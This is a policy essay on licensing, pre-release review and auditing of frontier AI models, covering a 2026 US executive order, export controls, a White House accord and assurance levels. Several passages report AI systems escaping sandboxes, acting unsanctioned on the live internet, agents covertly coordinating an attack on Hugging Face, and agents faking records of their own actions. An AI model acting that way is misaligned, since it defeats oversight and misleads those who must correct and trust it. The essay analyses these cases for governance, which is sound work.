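Supporters also want legal certainty. A developer that cannot predict what juries in 50 states will call negligent may find it hard to buy insurance or plan a release, and Lummis argues that predictable standards encourage safer development. But standards provide useful certainty only if they are clear and sound. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal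 depended on. The institute added that most of what would make the system work had yet to be built. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers against creating expectations too early about which regulations should exist and who should certify good faith. Protection from lawsuits would make an early mistake more harmful, because developers would have less reason to exceed the standard while the government improved it.

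The case for uniform rules is stronger. Sending three states three different versions of the same report adds little safety. The software industry group BSA argued that SB 813 risked moving California away from international standards, which would make assurance harder for businesses and consumers to understand. An international licence could help, since one set of tests would serve many countries.

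The FRONTIER Act's treatment of developers shows that uniform reporting rules do not require immunity from damages. Preemption also does harm if the national rules are weak. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, as the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. That draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act preempts a narrower set of state rules but sets no end date for the preemption.

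### How an international licence could enter a courtroom

A treaty might let each country decide how a licence affects lawsuits. In many countries, legislators would also have to pass a law before courts could apply the treaty's terms. The same licence could therefore block a claim in one country but have little effect on a similar claim in another.

Under SB 3444, a developer could satisfy the conditions for protection from lawsuits by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency. A legislature could easily add an international licence to such a list. An Illinois court would then have to dismiss a claim because of a decision made abroad, on evidence that the injured person might never see. The European Union, however, does not treat compliance with its own rules as a complete defence.

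The final version of SB 813 takes a better approach, because it lets a court consider an audit without being bound by it. A licence used as evidence of due care should come with a statement of what it covers and any unfavourable results. Suppose a licensed model transfers a customer's savings to a stranger, and the licensing body had tested the model for help with biological weapons but never for handling payments. The licence would be almost no evidence of whether the developer had taken enough care over payments, and the judge should tell the jury so. If legislators wanted a presumption instead, they could limit it to the properties and uses the body had tested, and withdraw it if the developer had withheld relevant evidence.

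Legislators could also tell courts to ignore the licence. That would prevent jurors from giving it too much weight, but if the tests were good, it would also exclude useful evidence. A developer that had passed a demanding examination could fairly object. Legislators could still let a breach of the licence count against the developer, much as the European directive does with breaches of mandatory safety rules. A developer that gave its model longer tasks than the licence allowed would then have to explain that decision in court.

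## The United States review of AI models before release

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but in the summer of 2026 the US government began examining some of them before their general release. For the leading American developers, this review is the closest thing to a licence. It is officially voluntary and mostly concerns hacking, and the government has kept the rules for it secret.

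### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified benchmarks of their advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get it early. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft had a 90-day window, which the White House shortened after the industry objected.

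The order states that nothing in this arrangement authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, a developer could therefore decline to take part and release its model anyway. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, criticised the order for still letting companies release powerful models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps, including criteria that cover too few models and a review too short to find the risks.

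The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to trusted partners, although JURIST and other outlets described them as the period before public release. The government's guaranteed review period therefore ends before anyone outside the developer and the government has used the model, so reviewers would have no record of ordinary use to examine.

### Three models held back

Within days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power, to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared people could get around the models' guardrails.

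OpenAI then limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. The company said it did not want this to become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and four days later Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5. In early July the Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release after further tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). Until then, only about 20 partners had been able to use it.

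Within weeks of denying that it was creating a licence, the government had thus decided when three models could reach the public. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the result a system of soft compliance, because a company has no room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. Her comment appears in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

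The dispute over Fable 5 shows how the lack of a formal process can hurt an applicant. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research behind the ban and found that Fable 5 posed no risk beyond those of other public models. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If he was right, the ban misled people about how dangerous Fable 5 was compared with its rivals. Outsiders could have checked this if the government had published its reasons.

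### A framework that only the companies have seen

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they showed it to representatives of more than ten companies at a closed meeting. 高 reports that the framework covers only closed models, which customers use through the developer's own servers, and for now leaves out models with published weights. No government can recall weights once they are published, so the review does not cover the releases where a mistake would be hardest to correct.

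CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. The day before, a group of policy advocates had asked Trump to release it in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Reed's *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (2026) reported that, in a later lawsuit over public records, the White House cyber office withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, citing national security among other grounds.

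In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner's questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An international licensing body would need an answer to the second question, because it could not test a model that an American developer was not allowed to share with it.

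Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers might learn from it. But the government could still disclose which risks the reviewers examined, how long they had, and whether they tested the model with its safety filters off, without revealing the questions. A bank told only that the government has cleared a model cannot tell what the clearance covers.

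### What a cyber review leaves out

The word "alignment" does not appear in the order. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes alignment, to AI security, which includes protection from cyberattacks. A cyber review measures whether a model can break into a computer system when told to, whereas an alignment review would have to assess whether the model might do so without being told.

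Suppose 1,000 models go through a cyber review and 200 of them are badly aligned. Reviewers hold back the 300 models that are best at hacking and clear the other 700. If alignment is unrelated to hacking skill, 60 of the 300 and 140 of the 700 are badly aligned. A cleared model is still 20% likely to be badly aligned, the same as before the review. The review would reduce harm, since the badly aligned models that passed would be worse at breaking into computer systems, but customers would be wrong to take clearance as evidence that a model behaves well.

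In 2026 the US government only briefly held back the AI models that were best at hacking. Three weeks after it was reported that officials had cleared GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute discovered that two of the reviewed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests. The American reviewers may have done their job well, since the reported concern about the Anthropic models was that people would defeat the guardrails, but guardrails against misuse do little if the model itself is looking for a way around the rules.

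A review before release also misses models that a developer uses only internally. In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a hacking test, and about 1,200 of them found an unintended way to communicate. Roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that Depp recounts in *Certified Uncertain*. The main model was an unreleased internal research system, so a 30-day window before release would not have applied to it.

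Officials and journalists described these reviews in words that readers could easily misunderstand. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Here the word meant agreement with national policy, but a reader who knew its technical meaning could take it for a finding about the model's propensities. News reports accurately said that the government had "cleared" GPT-5.6 and "signed off" on it. Neither Lutnick nor the reports claimed that a model was proven safe, but readers who inferred this would be falsely assured, much as people were by the certificates in aviation and finance.

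### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord covers more than the June order. The companies agreed to monitor their models' alignment as well as their capabilities, and to prevent models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An internal team checks those controls, an independent external auditor assesses whether they work, and a board committee receives the reports.

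The companies later agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for the controls and should aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

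The companies will have auditors a month before they are required to have standards, and they will set those standards themselves. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do very little. The companies also hire their own auditors, as banks once chose the agencies that rated their securities. A board committee that took alignment seriously could ask for a critical auditor and demanding standards, but the accord leaves that to the company.

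| Arrangement | Main subject | Power to stop a release | What the public has been told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review under the June order | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | None on paper | The order, but neither the framework nor the threshold |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Whether people could get around the guardrails | Yes | That the government imposed and later relaxed restrictions |
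| September accord | Whether the developer's own controls work | None | The commitments and deadlines |

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If public confidence rises in January because six companies have hired auditors, before any auditor has reported, no evidence will support the increase.

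### The case against approving models

Daniel Lyons, of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, set out the main objections in May, while the White House was considering mandatory vetting, in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026). His central claim is that AI models are unlike drugs, which have a fixed chemistry and risks that researchers can measure. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and a nearly endless range of inputs, so nobody can list what might go wrong or estimate how likely it is. Lyons concludes that certification could reduce some risks but would give "at most a false sense of security".

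Jeffrey Depp of the Committee for Justice, an American legal advocacy group, argues that no finite set of tests can show that a model will never behave unacceptably, because new users, tools and software updates keep creating situations that the tests did not cover. One of his main examples is the METR and Redwood Research investigation, in which investigators spent six days at OpenAI, reviewed about 1,300 long transcripts and used roughly $400,000 in donated computing credits, yet reached only preliminary answers. About 7% of the transcripts contained successfully faked records of what the agents had done. Depp also expects a developer to use a government certificate to advertise and to defend itself in court, where jurors might mistake it for a guarantee.

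The argument about finite tests would also count against drug approval, which is useful even though, as Depp accepts, no trial can show that a drug will suit every patient. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues make the more specific argument that a safety test is informative only if a causal theory connects its result to later performance. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at one speed should protect them at lower speeds, because engineers understand the forces involved. No comparable theory predicts how a deep learning model that behaves well in one situation will behave in another. Stanovsky and colleagues would therefore require human oversight in high-risk uses and clear communication about the risks elsewhere. Their argument rules out guarantees but allows narrower statistical claims based on large random samples of real use.

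Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, objects from a different political direction. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron, because software this flexible is too complex for anyone to vouch for, and harm arises from how people use it. Dobbe fears that a licence would help companies keep their products secret. He compares them to the Peanut Corporation of America. Despite a certification system, its chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until they got a negative result, and nine people died.

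Retesting can defeat even a good test. A contaminated batch with a 90% chance of failing each test would still have about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An AI developer could also adjust its model between attempts until it passed. This is a strong reason to make developers disclose every test. The peanut company's case does not count against certification itself, because a certifier that saw every result would have caught the company. Dobbe also wrote that the real risks of these models had nothing to do with their capabilities, which is hard to defend after the intrusions of 2026. His view that danger depends on the situation in which a model is used has held up much better, since Mythos 5 passed Anthropic's tests and then misbehaved in an exercise unlike any of them.

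Lyons and Depp add that requiring approval protects large companies from competitors. A $20 million review would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, and 40% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. A regulator could avoid much of this disparity by reviewing only the most capable models, few of which come from small companies, or by charging fees in proportion to revenue. Stopping large companies from influencing what the tests measure would be harder.

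### The case for approval

Supporters of approval usually argue from the scale of the possible harm. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that governments should be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. They wanted developers to have to show that risks stay within acceptable limits, as aviation companies do. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has long warned that such systems could escape human control.

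According to 高, Anthropic wants compulsory testing, independent assessment and a government power to block dangerous models. Google has proposed an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the federal government, to check voluntary safety audits. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, that the June order provides the framework for a workable system but should have made participation mandatory.

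The best reply supporters of licensing have to the critics is that developers certify themselves when there is no official approval. The public still gets reassurance from a system card, a company's rating of its own risk as "low", or an announcement of a planned audit, and these too can create more confidence than the evidence supports. A licensing body could at least demand the unfavourable results and refuse an applicant, which no customer of a large developer can do.

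Lyons would answer that self-policing worked with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic discovered the model's hacking abilities in its own tests, withheld it from the public, and gave a small group of companies access to help them strengthen their defences. This is a fair example, but it concerned a capability, which tests are relatively good at finding. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 a few months later missed a bad propensity. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial reason to withhold Mythos Preview, which could damage its customers' systems, but it released a less restrained version of Mythos 5 partly because its employees found that version more usable.

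Depp proposes continuous assurance instead of approval. The idea comes from drug manufacturing, where companies design quality into the process, check that the process works, and keep checking it after sales begin. This suits AI well because it would produce evidence from ordinary use. But, as Depp notes, American drug manufacturers must meet a legally enforceable minimum. The comparison therefore supports compulsory monitoring, even without approval before release. If regulators could not stop a model, a monitoring rule would depend on the developer's willingness to act on the results.

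Both sides could accept much of the other's argument. The finite-test objection defeats a certificate that calls a model safe, but not a power to refuse models that fail, because one serious lapse can justify a refusal. They would still disagree about how people interpret the regulator's decisions. A regulator that can refuse models must let others through, and people may take the lack of a refusal as an endorsement. If this led deployers to relax their precautions enough, refusing the worst models could still do net harm.

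### Refusing approval until the evidence is strong

One way for a licensing body to avoid a misleading approval is to withhold approval. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by Hinton and Bengio, called for prohibiting the development of AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The proposed prohibition would not cover every frontier model, but a licensing body could apply the same rule to any model whose alignment it could not establish.

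One objection is that this amounts to a ban. The signatories openly say that it does for superintelligence, and they would reply that a ban is right when a mistake could be irreversible. For other frontier models, whether it does depends on how much evidence the regulator requires. If the regulator required 95% confidence that serious misconduct happens in fewer than one in a billion uses, the developer would need about 3 billion trials without serious misconduct, which would take more than eight years at a million a day. If the threshold were one in 100,000, the trials would take about seven hours at the same rate.

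However, no number of trials would help if the model recognised them as tests. A regulator might then ask for evidence from real use, which the developer could not collect without releasing the model. A rule that strictly required this evidence before release would become a ban, even if nobody had intended one. A limited release could provide the evidence for a model whose mistakes people can detect and undo, but it would be a reckless way to learn whether a model would try to escape control.

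Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), however, that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they require strong evidence of harm before regulating. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waited might never see it. Casper and his co-authors think regulation should first aim to produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to register their models, report incidents and submit to outside assessment.

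This suggests separating two decisions that a licence usually combines. A government needs only modest evidence of danger to justify making developers disclose their tests and incidents, since disclosure is a small burden. It needs much stronger evidence to tell the public that a model is well aligned, so it could require disclosure immediately but withhold that assurance for years.

### Assurance levels

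A body that does approve models could grade its findings by how much assurance they provide. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors have limited access, much as outside evaluators already do. At higher levels, they see more of a company's private information and rely less on its claims. The highest level would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that distrust each other. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

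Grades distinguish between licenses that rest on very different examinations. In the earlier illustration, a test that missed 40% of dangerous models left 9.5% of the licensed models dangerous. A deeper audit that missed 10% would leave about 2.6%. If the public saw only the word "licensed" either way, it would not know about this nearly fourfold difference in risk.

An audit's level describes how much confidence its findings deserve. Even an audit at the highest level could find that a company's safeguards are poor. A developer could advertise the level as though it were a safety score, so the licensing body should always print the finding beside it. Giving auditors deeper access would do little to reveal faults that the developer had not discovered.

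### Approval for a stated use

A licence could also name the uses and permissions it covers. A regulator might approve a model to write code in a sealed environment but not to hold passwords for a power company's control system. Depp, who opposes licensing, uses almost the same contrast to argue that a single threshold for all frontier models makes little sense. Tying approval to a use addresses the kind of gradual expansion in a system's role that turned MCAS from a minor feature into a dangerous one, and a court could see from the approval what the regulator had examined.

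General-purpose models have too many possible uses for a regulator to assess each one. Ten tools that a customer can switch on or off allow 1,024 combinations, before counting different task lengths. The regulator would have to approve a few standard bundles and make customers stay within them. It would still miss interactions between a licensed model and software outside those bundles.

A limit written only in a licence does not restrain the model. Mythos 5 often tried to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's simulations, and it might also try to get around the limits in a licence. The developer would need to enforce those limits with technical barriers outside the model, such as servers that end any task after four hours or refuse connections to unapproved sites. Customers can remove such barriers once a developer publishes a model's weights, so the body should assess those models for the least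 restricted use it can reasonably foresee.

### Expiry and automatic reopening

An expiry date would stop an approval from remaining in force after its evidence no longer held, as happened with Makena. But a one-year licence for a frontier model could expire after most customers had moved to the next model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Mythos 5.1 was available to evaluators by October. Expiry would be more effective if a new version, a longer task limit or a new set of tools also ended the approval, though a developer that updates its model every week would then need a quick procedure for minor changes. Renewal can also become a formality, or not happen at all, as with TRUSTe's missed annual reviews.

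Automatic reopening covers the period between renewals. The licensing body would list events in advance, such as unauthorised access to an outside computer system or a finding that the developer withheld a test. If one occurred, the developer would have to justify the approval again, and the body would not first have to prove that the model was dangerous. After the first 737 MAX crash, a rule like this would have put the burden of justifying the aircraft's approval on Boeing. In July 2026, it would have reopened any approval of Mythos 5 as soon as Anthropic disclosed the intrusions, however reassuring the company's explanation.

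The rule can't work until someone notices an incident. If a model causes one serious incident a month and people notice one in ten, it will take ten months on average for the approval to be reopened. If they notice half, it will take two. The rule's benefit therefore depends heavily on monitoring, and it comes too late for whoever is harmed first.

It could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching its own records, and a company that expected to lose its licence might search less thoroughly. To reduce this problem, the body could suspend the licence when a developer conceals an incident, but respond to a self-reported one more leniently, perhaps with a prompt review and temporary limits on the model's access. Developers and regulators would still argue about what counts as an incident, so the list should define incidents by what the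 model did and leave its motives for the review.
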